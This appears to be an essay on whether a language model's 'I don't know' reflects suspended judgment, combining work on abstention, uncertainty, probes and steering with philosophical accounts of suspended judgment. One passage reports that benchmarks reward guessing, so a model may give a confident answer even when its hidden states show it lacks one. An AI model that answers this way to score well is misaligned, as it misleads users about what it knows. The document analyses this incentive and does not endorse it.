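# Suspended judgment and missing answers in language models

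## The question, and how a language model comes to give no answer

Suspended judgment is neutrality on a question one has considered. A juror who has weighed the evidence and finds it evenly balanced suspends judgment on whether the defendant is guilty. Someone who has never heard of the trial also has no belief about the defendant's guilt, but that is mere non-belief, and on most philosophical accounts suspending judgment requires more. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes output "I don't know" instead of an answer, but the words alone do not show whether the model is in anything like the juror's position.

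Five questions might all get this reply:

1. What is the birth year of a certain little-known local historian?
2. Who wrote the novel *Starlight Reverie*?
3. When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?
4. Does P equal NP?
5. Will a coin that someone flips tomorrow land heads or tails?

The birth year is a knowledge gap because the answer is known, perhaps from a parish register, but this model does not have it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a real case in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked a model for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

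*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) uses *Starlight Reverie* as an example of an invented book. A model asked who wrote it could at most learn that the book does not exist. Another example is *Casino Royale*, the title of both a 1967 film and a 2006 film. A model asked for the release date could have both dates and still be unable to tell which one the user wants.

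P versus NP is the question of whether a computer that can quickly check a solution can also quickly find one. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*, compare it to a Sudoku, which takes long to solve but seconds to check. The question is open, meaning that it is well formed but nobody has settled it yet. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 3 December 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow described it as the biggest open problem in mathematics. Like most computer scientists, Fortnow firmly believes that P does not equal NP, but he grants that this belief is not proof. So a question can be open even when the people who study it are confident of the answer. The coin is different because the even odds are all anyone has to go on.

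Two hypotheses could explain the reply "I don't know". The first is that the model represents the question as open, so that some internal state marks the matter as unsettled and leads to the reply. The second is that the model has only candidate answers with probabilities, and gives none of them when no probability is high enough. Both hypotheses fit the birth year, which has many candidates, each with a low probability. They predict different replies about P versus NP. A model that follows the experts will put a high probability on "no", so under the second hypothesis it should simply answer "no". A reply that the problem is unsolved does not decide between the hypotheses either, because the model may have memorised that fact as it memorises the date of a battle.

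### From next-word probabilities to "I don't know"

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. It writes by choosing one, adding it to the text and repeating the process. In an example from *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026), a model might give "be" the highest probability after "To be or not to".

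The choice of each token can follow a strict rule, always taking the most probable one, or it can be partly random. Randomness alone can change an answer. In *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026) asked one of Google's Gemma models who voiced Gomez in a cartoon version of *The Addams Family*. Under the strict rule, the model always answered John Astin, which the test counts as correct. When the choice was partly random, it sometimes answered Ted Cassidy.

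"I don't know" is a string of tokens, and a model divides probability between it and the possible answers. Suppose, for simplicity, that each reply is a single unit. For the local historian, a model spreads 75% of its probability evenly over fifty possible years, giving each 1.5%, and puts the other 25% on "I don't know". The strict rule outputs "I don't know", although the model puts three times as much probability on the fifty years combined. A rule that draws replies in proportion to their probabilities outputs a year three times in four. This arithmetic doesn't require the model to have a state that represents the question as open.

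A language model turns each token of its input into a list of numbers, called a hidden state, and revises that list layer by layer, drawing on the other tokens in the text. It then uses the final hidden state of the last token to compute the probabilities for the next one. Qwen3-4B, the small model that Itai and colleagues mainly study, has 36 layers and 2,560 numbers in each hidden state. If a model does represent a question as open, it should do so somewhere in these numbers.

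In pretraining, the first of two training stages, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. When "I don't know" appears in that text, it reflects the writer's ignorance, so the model learns where people write the phrase, not where its own answers would be wrong. Facts such as birthdays also follow no pattern, so the model can't use a general rule to work out the ones it hasn't learned. If a fifth of the birthday facts in the training text occur exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to give false answers on at least a fifth of birthday facts.

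Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant. Developers train the model further on selected prompts paired with good replies, and then on replies that people have ranked. At this stage, the model can learn to say "I don't know" about itself. If the examples pair questions that the model answers badly with admissions of ignorance, training makes the model more likely to admit ignorance on similar questions. The model might treat questions as similar because every answer has a low probability, because some internal state marks the question as unsettled, or because of something as shallow as an unfamiliar name.

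Kalai and colleagues point out that most standard tests for language models encourage guessing, because they award a point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a random guess at a birthday, with about one chance in 365 of being right, has a better expected score than admitting ignorance. A model may therefore output an answer even when its hidden states contain clear signs that it lacks one, which is a good reason to examine the hidden states as well as the replies.

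### Abstention and safety refusal

A model may also withhold an answer that it could give. For example, it may decline to write a tutorial on picking a front-door lock because the tutorial could help a burglar. Itai and colleagues, who use this example, follow a survey by Wen and colleagues in calling all such withholding "abstention". They sort abstention by cause: an ambiguous query, a limit of the model's knowledge, or a conflict with human values.

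For the question of suspended judgment, it works better to define abstention narrowly, as a model's not giving an answer because it lacks a sound basis for one. In a safety refusal, the model declines because an answer could do harm. A reliable reference book would end the abstention about the historian's birth year, but even the best manual on locks would not change the safety refusal, because missing knowledge was never the reason for it. The wording of a response is a poor guide to which of the two it is, since "I can't help with that" fits both. Only experiments can show whether they share mechanisms inside the model.

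### Uncertainty that more knowledge would remove

Machine-learning researchers call uncertainty epistemic if more knowledge would remove it and aleatoric, from the Latin word for dice, if it would not. Hüllermeier and Waegeman's *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) gives a coin flip as the standard aleatoric case. Only Laplace's demon, an imagined being that knows the position and motion of every particle, could predict the flip with better than even odds. The paper contrasts this with a question that has the same two possible answers, where a person might be just as unsure but could look up the answer. The same holds for language models. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) states that no additional training data "would enable a better prediction than 50%" for a fair coin.

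A common formula separates the two. Take the versions of a model that fit its training data, call each version θ, and write y for the answer to a question x. Then

H(y | x) = E[H(y | x, θ)] + I(y; θ | x)

H is entropy, a measure of spread that equals 1 bit for a 50–50 choice and 0 for a certainty. The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the aleatoric part, the average uncertainty within each version, and the last term is the epistemic part, which measures how much the versions disagree. If the coin is known to be fair, every version gives 50–50, so the average is 1 bit and the disagreement is 0. Suppose instead the coin has either two heads or two tails, with equal odds. Each version then gives one outcome a probability of 1, so the average is 0 and the disagreement is 1 bit.

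Researchers disagree even about this simple case. In *Position*, Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) describe a rival school that measures epistemic uncertainty by how many models remain possible. Only two remain here, so by that measure the epistemic uncertainty is close to zero.

*Casino Royale* fits the scheme even less well. In *From Answers to Interpretations*, Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026) class ambiguity as aleatoric. One of their examples is "When did the series The Office end?", which could refer to the British or the American series. Knowing more facts would not resolve the ambiguity, because it is in the question. Kirchhof and colleagues object that a chatbot can remove the uncertainty by asking the user which series they mean. That objection seems right, but the practical advice of Nahum and colleagues still holds. They recommend a clarifying question or abstention when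 the question is ambiguous, and a hedged answer or a search when the model lacks knowledge.

"Epistemic" also covers both the birth year and P versus NP. More knowledge would settle either question, but somebody already knows the birth year, while nobody knows whether P equals NP. An open question can also be answered after a model's training has ended. VP versus VNP, an algebraic relative of P versus NP, was open from the late 1970s until Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof on 23 November 2026, as Aaronson (2026) recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. For a model whose training ended earlier, the open question became a knowledge gap that day, even though the model's parameters stayed the same.

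A single confidence figure hides all these differences, a complaint Taparia and colleagues make about most existing measures. The best answer can have a low probability because fifty years are possible, because the question fits two films, or because it asks about a coin toss. A high probability can also mislead. Nahum and colleagues describe how a model that has information about only one reading of an ambiguous question may give the same answer to every reading. A model that had information only about the 2006 *Casino Royale* would output 2006 with high confidence, and its answers would show no sign that the question was ambiguous.

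### Directions, probes and steering

Hidden states may contain information that the confidence figure leaves out. One simple way to look for it is to find a direction in the space of hidden states along which some property varies. Itai and colleagues do this by recording the hidden state at the last token of each question in two contrasting groups, averaging the states within each group, and subtracting one average from the other.

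As a simplified example, suppose each hidden state has only two numbers. Three questions about invented novels produce the hidden states (4, 6), (5, 7) and (6, 5), and three about real novels produce (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 1). The averages are (5, 6) and (2, 2). Subtracting the second from the first gives (3, 4), which has length 5 because 3² + 4² = 5². Dividing by the length gives the direction (0.6, 0.8).

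Such a direction can reflect any consistent difference between the two groups. If the questions about invented novels were longer than those about real ones, the direction would partly reflect length. Itai and colleagues therefore fill one template, "Who wrote the novel ...?", once with *Starlight Reverie* and once with *Pride and Prejudice*, and compute each direction from 64 pairs built this way. This helps but cannot remove every difference. *Pride and Prejudice* appears very often in training text, so the direction might reflect how familiar a title is rather than whether the question has an answer.

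A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to detect a property from hidden states. The direction (0.6, 0.8) already gives a simple probe, which multiplies the first number of a hidden state by 0.6 and the second by 0.8, then adds the results. The invented novels score 7.2, 8.6 and 7.6, and the real ones 2.2, 3.6 and 2.6. A cutoff of 5.3, halfway between the group averages, separates all six correctly. A new question with the hidden state (4, 5) scores 6.4, so the probe labels its novel as invented.

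A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Suppose the later layers of this toy model compute the probability of "I don't know" from the first number alone. A probe that reads only the second number, with a cutoff at 4, still sorts all six questions correctly, but an experimenter could set that number to any value without changing the reply.

Millière and Buckner call this kind of decoding "merely correlational" and look to interventions for evidence of causation. In their example, Lasri and colleagues erased the information about singular and plural from a model's hidden states, and the model became worse at matching verbs to their subjects. This is strong evidence that the model had been using that information.

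The usual intervention for abstention is steering, which means adding a multiple of the direction to a hidden state, or subtracting one, while the model runs to see how the output changes. For the real novel with hidden state (2, 3), adding 5 times (0.6, 0.8) gives (5, 7), the same state that one of the invented novels produced. If the model then outputs "I don't know" about a book whose author it would otherwise have named, the change along this direction caused the abstention.

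It remains unclear how the change led to the abstentions. It may have altered a state that represents the question as open, lowered the probability of every answer, or merely made the words "I don't know" more likely, and the number of abstentions would look the same in each case. Itai and colleagues leave open what their directions represent. A large change can also move a hidden state far from any that ordinary text produces, and the output may then become repetitive. Careful researchers therefore test several strengths and compare the direction with random ones of the same size.

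## What philosophers mean by suspending judgment

Philosophers disagree about what it takes to suspend judgment on a question, and so about what one would have to find inside a model to show that it does. Nearly all agree that lacking a belief is not enough. McGrath's *Is Suspension of Judgment a Question-Directed Attitude?* gives the example of a coffee cup, which has no beliefs but does not suspend judgment. Lacking a belief while understanding the question is not enough either. Someone who has never wondered whether it snowed in Chicago on 22 December 1974 can understand the question, but she isn't suspending judgment on it.

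On an older definition, a person suspends judgment on a proposition if she has considered it and neither believes nor disbelieves it. Jane Friedman, whose papers started much of the current debate, attacked this definition in 2013 with two kinds of counterexample, which Guilielmo recounts in *Suspended Judgement Rebooted*. In one, a man starts thinking about a question but stops when a plumber calls to fix his leaky shower. While he is describing the leak, he has considered the question and has no belief about the answer, yet he isn't suspending judgment. In the other, a man thought about a question five years ago and has since lost track of where he stood on it.

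In *Why Suspend Judging?*, Friedman (2017) takes suspended judgment to be an attitude in its own right, like belief. This raises the question of why a person whose evidence is too weak to support a belief should suspend judgment, as well as not holding the belief. Friedman answers that people suspend judgment in order to inquire.

### A state of mind about a question

The content of a belief is a proposition, such as that grass is green, which can be true or false. Friedman (2024), in *Suspension of judgment is a question-directed attitude*, argues that the content of suspended judgment is a question. Her first argument comes from grammar. In English, we can say that Sam suspends judgment about whether grass is green, who is going to the party or how many sunny days Winnipeg has in a year, but "Sam suspends judgment that grass is green" is ungrammatical. "Believe" takes "that" but not "whether",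 while "know" takes both. Friedman grants that this argument is not decisive.

Friedman's second argument is against the reply that suspending judgment on a question is an attitude toward its possible answers. That view is easy to state for a yes-or-no question, which has only two answers, but Friedman asks what the earth's core is made of. The possible answers include nickel, lead, bubble gum and every other substance. A person who lacks the concept of sulfur can't grasp the proposition that the core is made of sulfur, so he can't have any attitude toward it. He can still understand the question and suspend judgment on it, so suspending judgment can't consist in having an attitude toward every possible answer.

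That argument succeeds against the view it targets, but it does not rule out other accounts based on propositions. Someone who has never heard of sulfur can still believe that he does not know what the core is made of, which is a belief in a single proposition. McGrath agrees that people suspend judgment on questions, but adds that beliefs may explain how a person relates to a question. For example, a person is opinionated about who was the greatest president if he believes of some president that he was the greatest.

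Friedman's more disputed claim is that suspending judgment on a question resembles asking it. She counts suspended judgment among what she calls interrogative attitudes, along with wondering, curiosity and similar states. Someone who wonders what time a lecture starts typically wants to know, and it makes little sense to wonder about what one already knows. By contrast, a person can understand the question "What time does the lecture start?" without caring about the answer, and even while knowing that the lecture starts at noon.

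### Suspending judgment and inquiring

Friedman proposes that a person suspends judgment on a question if and only if she is inquiring into it. By "inquiring" she means a state of mind, not an activity. A detective and a rubbish collector may pick up the same items at a crime scene, but only the detective does so to find out who committed the crime. In Friedman's phrase, the detective has the question on her research agenda, which means that she aims to answer it and is at least minimally sensitive to relevant information. She can be in this state even on days when she does no work on the case.

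The argument that inquiring requires suspending judgment begins with the observation that remarks such as "I know who won the election, but I'm curious about who won" sound terrible. Yet people do sometimes wonder about things they know. A woman who has put her keys in her tennis bag may forget this and spend twenty minutes wondering where they are, although the knowledge is in her memory all along. Friedman concludes that wondering about something one knows is possible but faulty. She states this as the Ignorance Norm: a person who knows the answer to a question ought not to wonder about it, be curious about it or inquire into it.

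Friedman then explains the norm. Knowing an answer involves believing it. If wondering involves suspending judgment, the woman looking for her keys both believes an answer and suspends judgment on the question. This is the same kind of conflict as having two contradictory beliefs.

Friedman is more tentative about the other half of the claim, that suspending judgment requires inquiring. Her main example is the colour of Thomas Jefferson's Ferrari. Once a person realises that Jefferson had no Ferrari, she should neither inquire into its colour nor suspend judgment on it, as one would expect if suspending judgment puts a question on the research agenda. The ordinary use of "suspend" also fits, since officials suspend a match for rain if they plan to resume it and cancel it otherwise. The idea has ancient roots. Sextus Empiricus, the main source on the Pyrrhonian sceptics, contrasted people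 who think they have discovered the truth with the sceptics, who are still investigating.

Masny (2020), in *Friedman on suspended judgment*, objects to the form of both arguments. It is inappropriate to intend to run a marathon in under an hour while knowing that the world record is over two hours, and we can explain why without positing a further attitude within the intention. The conflict between knowing and inquiring may be just as direct. Masny adds that Friedman's reasoning would link any interrogative attitude to any other, so that everyone who inquired into a question would also be curious about it. His counterexample is a mildly depressed police officer with thirty years' service who is assigned a bicycle theft. The officer collects evidence and interviews witnesses because he wants to do his job well, but he isn't curious about who the thief is. The example is convincing, and it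 shows that Friedman's explanation is one of several that fit the same facts, though it doesn't refute her claim about suspended judgment.

McGrath attacks the claim more directly, with a counterexample to each half. In the first, a baseball umpire is trying to decide whether the last pitch was a strike. He is inquiring, but he is also trying to reach a judgment immediately, so it seems wrong to say that he is suspending it. In the second, a person has to judge whether someone is to lose a job. There is little evidence so far, but decisive evidence will arrive next week. She worries that she will judge too early, so she makes herself incurious about the matter until then. McGrath thinks that she is still suspending judgment, although she has no inquiring attitude.

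Friedman replies that a person who loses all interest in a question returns to what she calls the null state, which is non-belief without suspended judgment. Keeping a question in mind takes effort, and it is hard to see why anyone would make that effort for a question they did not care about. If even a mild interest remains, Friedman accepts that the person suspends judgment. She also admits that intuition alone does not show which state the incurious person is in, so her verdict depends on the theory that the case was supposed to test.

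Friedman has changed her mind about people who are still thinking, such as the umpire. In 2013 she held that someone interrupted while wondering had not yet suspended judgment. She now holds that anyone wondering about a question is already suspending judgment on it. On this view, a person first searches her memory for the answer. If she finds nothing, she may put the question on a mental to-do list, and she suspends judgment at that moment. The plumber case can still count against the older definition, but now because the man suspended judgment while he was wondering and stopped when he dropped the question.

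### Could suspended judgment be a middling credence?

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. A simple proposal is that a person suspends judgment on a proposition when her credence in it is too low for belief and too high for disbelief. For example, if belief requires a credence above 0.9 and disbelief requires one below 0.1, she suspends judgment when her credence is from 0.1 to 0.9.

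In "Rational Agnosticism and Degrees of Belief" (2013), Friedman used conjunctions against this proposal. Suppose that someone has tossed ten fair coins out of sight. For each coin, a person has a credence of 0.5 that it landed heads, and she suspends judgment on whether it did. Because the tosses are independent, her credence that all ten landed heads should be

0.5¹⁰ = 1/1024 ≈ 0.001

On the simple proposal, she disbelieves that all ten landed heads. But since she has seen none of the coins, she may seem as free to suspend judgment on all ten together as on each one. The same goes for the proposition that at least one landed heads, which has a credence of about 0.999. Adding coins would bring these credences as close to 0 and 1 as we like, so no band that stops short of 0 and 1 is wide enough for every case. A band covering everything between 0 and 1 would count all these cases as suspended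 judgment, but then a person would believe only what she was completely certain of.

A defender of the proposal can accept that the person disbelieves that all ten coins landed heads. A ticket in a fair lottery of 10,000 tickets, which McGrath describes as a standard example, raises the same choice. The holder's credence that the ticket will lose is 0.9999, and philosophers ask whether the holder is justified in believing that it will lose or should suspend judgment. Anyone who thinks the odds alone justify the belief will probably say the same about the coins, while those who think the holder should wait for the draw have a reason to side with Friedman. The coin example is therefore only as convincing as the view that a very high probability can fall short of justifying belief.

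Another reply is that a person with little evidence may have an imprecise credence, which covers a range of values instead of one exact number. Suppose her credence in each of ten independent propositions ranges from 0.1 to 0.9. Her credence in their conjunction then ranges from 0.1¹⁰, one in ten billion, to 0.9¹⁰, about 0.35. If suspending judgment means having a credence with a wide enough range, she can suspend judgment on the conjunction as well as on its parts. This reply works where evidence is scarce, but not for the coins, because someone who knows they are fair has exact credences about them.

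Scott Sturgeon's account of suspended judgment combines confidence with commitment. Friedman lists it among the views that identify suspended judgment with "mushy" confidence, while Guilielmo describes it as an intermediate level of confidence. Sturgeon holds that suspended judgment is a "committed neutrality", more than the absence of belief and disbelief. Such a view explains why the coffee cup doesn't suspend judgment, since the cup has no level of confidence in anything. But a credence of 0.001 is neither intermediate nor mushy, so on this view the person with the ten coins still has to count as disbelieving the conjunction.

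McGrath objects that having a middling credence is not enough for suspending judgment. A person may have a credence of 0.4 that a neighbour's middle name was Alfred, left over in memory for no good reason. If that counted as suspending judgment, everyone would constantly be suspending judgment on a vast number of matters they never think about. A middling credence may not be necessary either. A newcomer to a technical field may think it silly to have any precise credence about its debates, and so suspend both judgment and credence. Allowing imprecise credences might account for the newcomer, but it would not answer the objection about the neighbour's name.

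The best evidence that the two states differ is that a reason for one may not be a reason for the other. In *Being Neutral*, McGrath describes a patient with skin spots that are probably harmless, who will get a definitive test result in a few days. The coming result is a good reason to put off judgment, but no reason to have a middling credence now. In another case, an official is about to destroy the only document that bears on whether a political leader ordered the torture of a prisoner. The document makes it about 50% likely that the leader did. That is a reason to have a middling credence, but there is no point in putting off judgment, because the evidence will only get worse. McGrath calls the middling state agnosticism and uses "suspending judgment" only for putting off judgment.

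### Beliefs about oneself, and putting off judgment

Masny tries to explain suspended judgment in terms of ordinary beliefs and intentions. Friedman had argued that no such account could work. She objected to a view, which Masny traces to Bertrand Russell, that a person suspends judgment if she believes she doesn't know the answer. Someone might believe that Tenzing Norgay reached the summit of Everest and also believe that her evidence is too weak for her to know it. She isn't suspending judgment, because she already believes an answer.

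Masny replies that the example doesn't count against a view he takes from Crawford, which requires that the person have no belief either way and believe that she has none. Friedman also argued that young children and animals can be curious without being able to represent their own minds. Masny answers that being curious is different from suspending judgment. He adds that the evidence about such abilities is mixed, since crows and chimpanzees have passed some tests of whether they track what others believe.

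Crawford's two conditions still leave something out. Ada correctly believes that she has no belief about whether her flight will leave late. Five minutes before the scheduled departure, an official announces a repair that will take an hour. Ada forms no belief, and continues to say that she is suspending judgment. Something has gone wrong, but nothing in the two conditions explains what. Masny therefore adds a third. On his account, a person suspends judgment on whether p if and only if

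1. she believes that she neither believes nor disbelieves that p;
2. she neither believes nor disbelieves that p;
3. she intends to judge that p or that not-p.

The intention gives Ada a reason to respond to the announcement. It also makes Masny's view closer to Friedman's than his criticisms suggest, because both views require the person to aim at an answer.

McGrath weakens this requirement. On the version he finds most plausible, suspending judgment means postponing it, which is not judging because one aims to judge later or once some condition is met. He compares this with practical decisions. Eleanor is buying coffee for Michael, who usually drinks it black. When the barista asks what to make, she says "hang on a moment" and goes to ask him. She is suspending her decision, whereas Chidi, who is trying hard to choose a drink but hasn't managed to yet, isn't suspending his.

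The comparison supports McGrath's main argument against Friedman. A curious person may rush to a judgment, whereas someone who suspends judgment puts it off for a time. Curiosity alone therefore leaves out what seems most distinctive of suspended judgment. In McGrath's own account, suspending judgment is something a person does, so the account applies poorly to people who are neutral without having put anything off. He accepts this and says many of them are agnostic in his sense.

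### Wagner's forms of indecision

Wagner (2024), in *Committing to Indecision*, argues that there are several kinds of suspended judgment, which relate to inquiry in different ways. She starts with plain indecision. A person is undecided about a question if it is or has been on her research agenda, at least two answers still seem possible to her, and she has not settled on any of them. Asked for the smallest planet in the solar system, she may rule out Jupiter and Saturn and remain undecided among the other six. This kind of indecision involves no commitment. Wagner's example is Uriah, an amateur astronomer who has read several theories about what, if anything, happened before the Big Bang. None has convinced him yet, and he is still looking.

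Wagner describes suspending judgment as an act of committing to indecision. In agnostic suspension, a person treats her indecision as the outcome of her inquiry and closes the question. An example is Agnes, a theoretical physicist who has worked on a question for decades. She has concluded that science will never establish the answer, and she has stopped looking for it.

Precautionary suspension keeps the question open. A juror who has heard the first of four eyewitnesses feels inclined to think the defendant guilty. She commits to staying undecided until she has heard the other three, so that she can listen to them fairly. This is close to McGrath's postponement.

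In hypothetical suspension, a person keeps a belief but reasons as if undecided about it. For example, a lay judge has good reason to believe what he heard on an illegally obtained recording, but the law bars him from using it. He still believes what he heard, but he considers the defendant's guilt as if he were undecided about what the recording contains.

Wagner's best argument for separating Agnes from Uriah concerns changes of mind. Suppose Agnes hears that a colleague who used to share her doubts now accepts a new theory. She knows no details of the theory, so she has no new evidence for any particular answer, but she may have lost her reason for giving up the search. She becomes undecided again and resumes searching. Since she had no belief about the answer before or after, her change of mind makes sense only if there are two neutral states for her to move between.

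### Suspending judgment without commitment

Guilielmo doubts that suspended judgment involves any commitment. A pedestrian about to cross a busy street sees a car coming and can't tell whether it will stop. She suspends judgment, but it is hard to see what she has committed herself to. On Guilielmo's account, a person suspends judgment when she has finished examining a matter and, as a direct result, neither believes nor disbelieves the proposition, because she can't make a non-arbitrary judgment. The examination can be brief and need not involve conscious reasoning.

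This definition repairs the older one. The man with the leaky shower stopped considering his question but did not finish, just as a cook who stops to answer the door has not finished cooking. In the forgetting case, the person's earlier examination of the question does not cause their present lack of belief. Guilielmo holds that Friedman's interest in the answer, Masny's belief about oneself and McGrath's postponement may follow suspended judgment but are not part of it.

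Guilielmo's account is the simplest of the rivals and best suits quick, everyday cases, but it has trouble with the juror. She has heard one of four witnesses, so her examination is incomplete, and she is holding back a judgment that she could make. By Guilielmo's conditions she is not suspending judgment, although American judges regularly instruct jurors in her position to suspend judgment.

Flamini (2024), in *An Account of Suspended Judgment as Suspended Acceptance*, separates suspended judgment from belief altogether. He borrows the idea of acceptance from the philosopher Jonathan Cohen. To accept a proposition is to rely on it as a premise for a particular purpose, which a person can do without believing it. A lawyer can accept that her client is innocent without having any opinion about it. To suspend acceptance is to deliberately use neither a proposition nor its negation as such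 a premise. When a question has many possible answers, a person can rule some out and still suspend judgment, as long as at least one is left open.

In Flamini's main case, a detective hates a politician and believes, partly because of media reports, that he is a murderer. She knows that her dislike should not guide the investigation, so she relies on neither his guilt nor his innocence and gathers all the relevant evidence. The murderer turns out to be the politician's wife. The detective believed an answer throughout the investigation, and she could coherently hold that belief while suspending acceptance.

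Suspended acceptance doesn't require inquiry into the same question either. A woman who is certain that the Earth is round may take neither side when she talks to a flat-earther friend, to avoid an argument. Her only open question is how to behave. Flamini grants that "suspending judgment" is ambiguous and that neither woman suspends her belief. His cases therefore don't refute the other accounts as accounts of neutral opinion, but they show that someone can deliberately behave neutrally while holding a firm belief.

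### The settled agnostic and the person who double-checks

Agnes is a problem for the view that suspending judgment requires inquiring, because she has stopped. Friedman discusses a similar case, in which a detective has followed every lead and thinks she is very unlikely to learn how a thief escaped from a building. The detective can still be curious, and Friedman sees nothing wrong with that. A person may wonder how many times Henry VIII ate custard in 1512 while knowing that no more evidence will turn up. If Agnes is still curious in this way, Friedman can count her as inquiring.

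But Wagner describes Agnes as having taken the question off her research agenda. Friedman might point out that Agnes would still respond to new evidence if she came across it, but Wagner notes that the same is true of people who have settled on a belief. If this were enough for inquiry, every open-minded believer would be inquiring into everything she believed. If it isn't enough, Friedman has to say that Agnes is in the null state, like someone who has never cared about the question, which is hard to accept of a physicist who can explain in detail why she takes no side.

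Masny's account has the same difficulty. He thinks it is inappropriate to suspend judgment on a question one believes cannot be settled, just as it would be inappropriate to intend to jump across the English Channel. Agnes probably has no intention to judge, so she fails his third condition. McGrath can count her as suspending judgment if she still aims to judge should decisive evidence ever appear. Guilielmo can count her even if she has no such aim, since she finished her examination and could not reach a judgment. Her case is good evidence that suspending judgment, in at least one familiar sense, does not require inquiring.

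Double-checking is a problem for the claim that inquiring requires suspending judgment. In Wagner's example, Richard believes that a film starts at 8 pm because that is when he and his friends have usually met. To be safe, he checks the cinema's programme online. He is inquiring into the starting time while still believing it is 8 pm. On Friedman's account, he must also be suspending judgment about the starting time, which conflicts with his belief.

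Friedman accepts a version of this result for people who check what they already know. She says the Ignorance Norm makes such checking inappropriate in one respect, though it may be fine in others, and that someone who checks incessantly is clearly doing something wrong. But a single check before an important appointment does not seem wrong in any respect. Masny also points out that there is little wrong with saying that Ada believes her flight will leave late and is investigating whether it will, but it sounds much worse to say that she believes it and suspends judgment on it.

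Wagner treats double-checking as hypothetical suspension. Richard, who is double-checking when a film starts, sets his belief aside for the purpose of checking and keeps it in every other respect. On this view, an honest check still requires some kind of suspension, but the word no longer implies neutrality, because Richard still has a belief about the start time. If suspended judgment has to be neutral, then people can inquire without it.

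The accounts place the following requirements on a person who suspends judgment on a question.

| Account | What the person must have or do | Must she aim at an answer? | Can she also believe an answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older definition | Have considered the question and neither believe nor disbelieve | No | No |
| Middling credence | Have a credence too low for belief and too high for disbelief | No | No |
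| Friedman | Have an attitude whose content is the question, with at least a mild interest in the answer | Yes, though she need not be doing anything about it | Yes, but the two conflict |
| Masny | Neither believe nor disbelieve, believe this about herself, and intend to judge | Yes | No |
| McGrath | Put off judgment | Only later, or once some condition is met | Not if she is rational and her mind is not divided |
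| Wagner: agnostic | Be undecided and treat this as the outcome of her inquiry | No, she has closed the question | No |
| Wagner: precautionary | Be undecided and commit to staying so until some condition is met | Yes, she keeps the question open | No |
| Wagner: hypothetical | Set a belief aside and inquire as if undecided about it | Yes, to the question she is inquiring into | Yes, she keeps the belief |
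| Guilielmo | Finish examining the matter and, as a direct result, be unable to judge | Only during the examination | No |
| Flamini | Deliberately leave at least one answer open when choosing premises, and rely on none as true | No, only at a decision about what to do or think | Yes |

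## What would count as suspended judgment in a language model

Philosophers wrote their accounts of suspended judgment for people, so applying them to a machine takes some work. Classifiers are an easy place to start, because they choose from a fixed list of answers. Daniela Schuster's *Abstaining Machine Learning* (2024) compares suspended judgment with the behavior of classifiers that can also choose none of the answers. One of her examples is a classifier that sorts pictures of dogs into huskies, Labradors, dachshunds and retrievers.

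### Classifiers that abstain

Schuster uses the term "outlier abstention" for cases where a classifier abstains because an input is too unlike its training examples. A dog-breed classifier should abstain on a picture of a cat, and it may also abstain on a dog in snow if all its training pictures come from summer. In ambiguity abstention, the classifier abstains because the input fits more than one answer, as when a dog has the size of a retriever and the coat of a Labrador.

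Schuster matches outliers and ambiguous inputs with two kinds of justification for suspending judgment. An outlier gives the classifier a positive reason to abstain, while an ambiguous picture fails to give it enough reason to choose any one breed. The match is imperfect for chance outcomes, such as whether a ticket will win a fair lottery. Philosophers also count chance as a positive reason to suspend judgment, but for a classifier a chance outcome is a case of ambiguity, because the same input goes with different answers.

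In what Schuster calls attached abstention, a separate component decides whether a classifier abstains. It may screen out unsuitable inputs before the classifier runs, or block any answer whose certainty falls below a threshold. In merged abstention, the classifier learns to abstain as one of its outputs. Its developers can label some training pictures, such as blurred ones, "abstention", or they can leave the labels alone and change the loss, the penalty that training reduces. For example, the loss might be 0 for a correct answer, 1 for a wrong answer and 0.2 for abstaining.

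Schuster thinks merged abstention is closer to suspended judgment than abstention by an added component is, because suspended judgment responds to the same question as belief and disbelief. A merged classifier responds to the question about the breed by abstaining. When a threshold blocks the answer "husky", the classifier has already answered that question, and the added component checks whether the answer is certain enough, which is a separate question.

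She thinks merged classifiers trained without abstention labels come closest to ordinary suspended judgment, because their abstention reflects uncertainty that better evidence could remove. Training a classifier on pictures labelled "abstention" makes abstaining one more correct answer, which she compares with concluding that a question has no determinate answer.

A rule that Schuster mentions in a footnote, due to Chow, makes the contrast harder to observe. If the likeliest breed has probability p, answering costs 1 − p on average. With a penalty of 0.2 for abstaining, the classifier does best to abstain whenever

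1 − p > 0.2, that is, whenever p < 0.8

An attached component with a threshold of 0.8 would abstain on exactly the same pictures, given the same probabilities, so outputs alone can't show which kind of abstention a system has. Any difference must lie in how the system learned or how it computes its output.

Learned abstention can also depend on a superficial feature. In an experiment that Schuster describes, Thulasidasan and colleagues smudged a tenth of their training images and gave those images random labels. No image was labeled "abstention", but the classifier learned to abstain when it detected the smudge. That was a sensible response to the training data, though a smudge doesn't indicate whether a new image is hard to classify.

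### From classifiers to text generators

Schuster sets aside systems that generate text, and her distinctions become less sharp for language models. A developer can attach abstention to a model with a program that blocks low-confidence answers. Training on questions paired with "I don't know" resembles using abstention labels. Rewarding "I don't know" more than a wrong answer but less than a right one resembles the method without labels. A developer can use all three on the same model.

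In any language model, "I don't know" competes with the possible answers for probability, so abstention is always merged in that sense. But a single network could also have attached abstention, if earlier layers selected an answer and later layers checked how confident the model is in it. Schuster doubts that a separate component can assess the classifier's *own* evidence, and this doubt would be weaker if one network did both jobs. Her other point, that the system has already selected an answer, would still apply.

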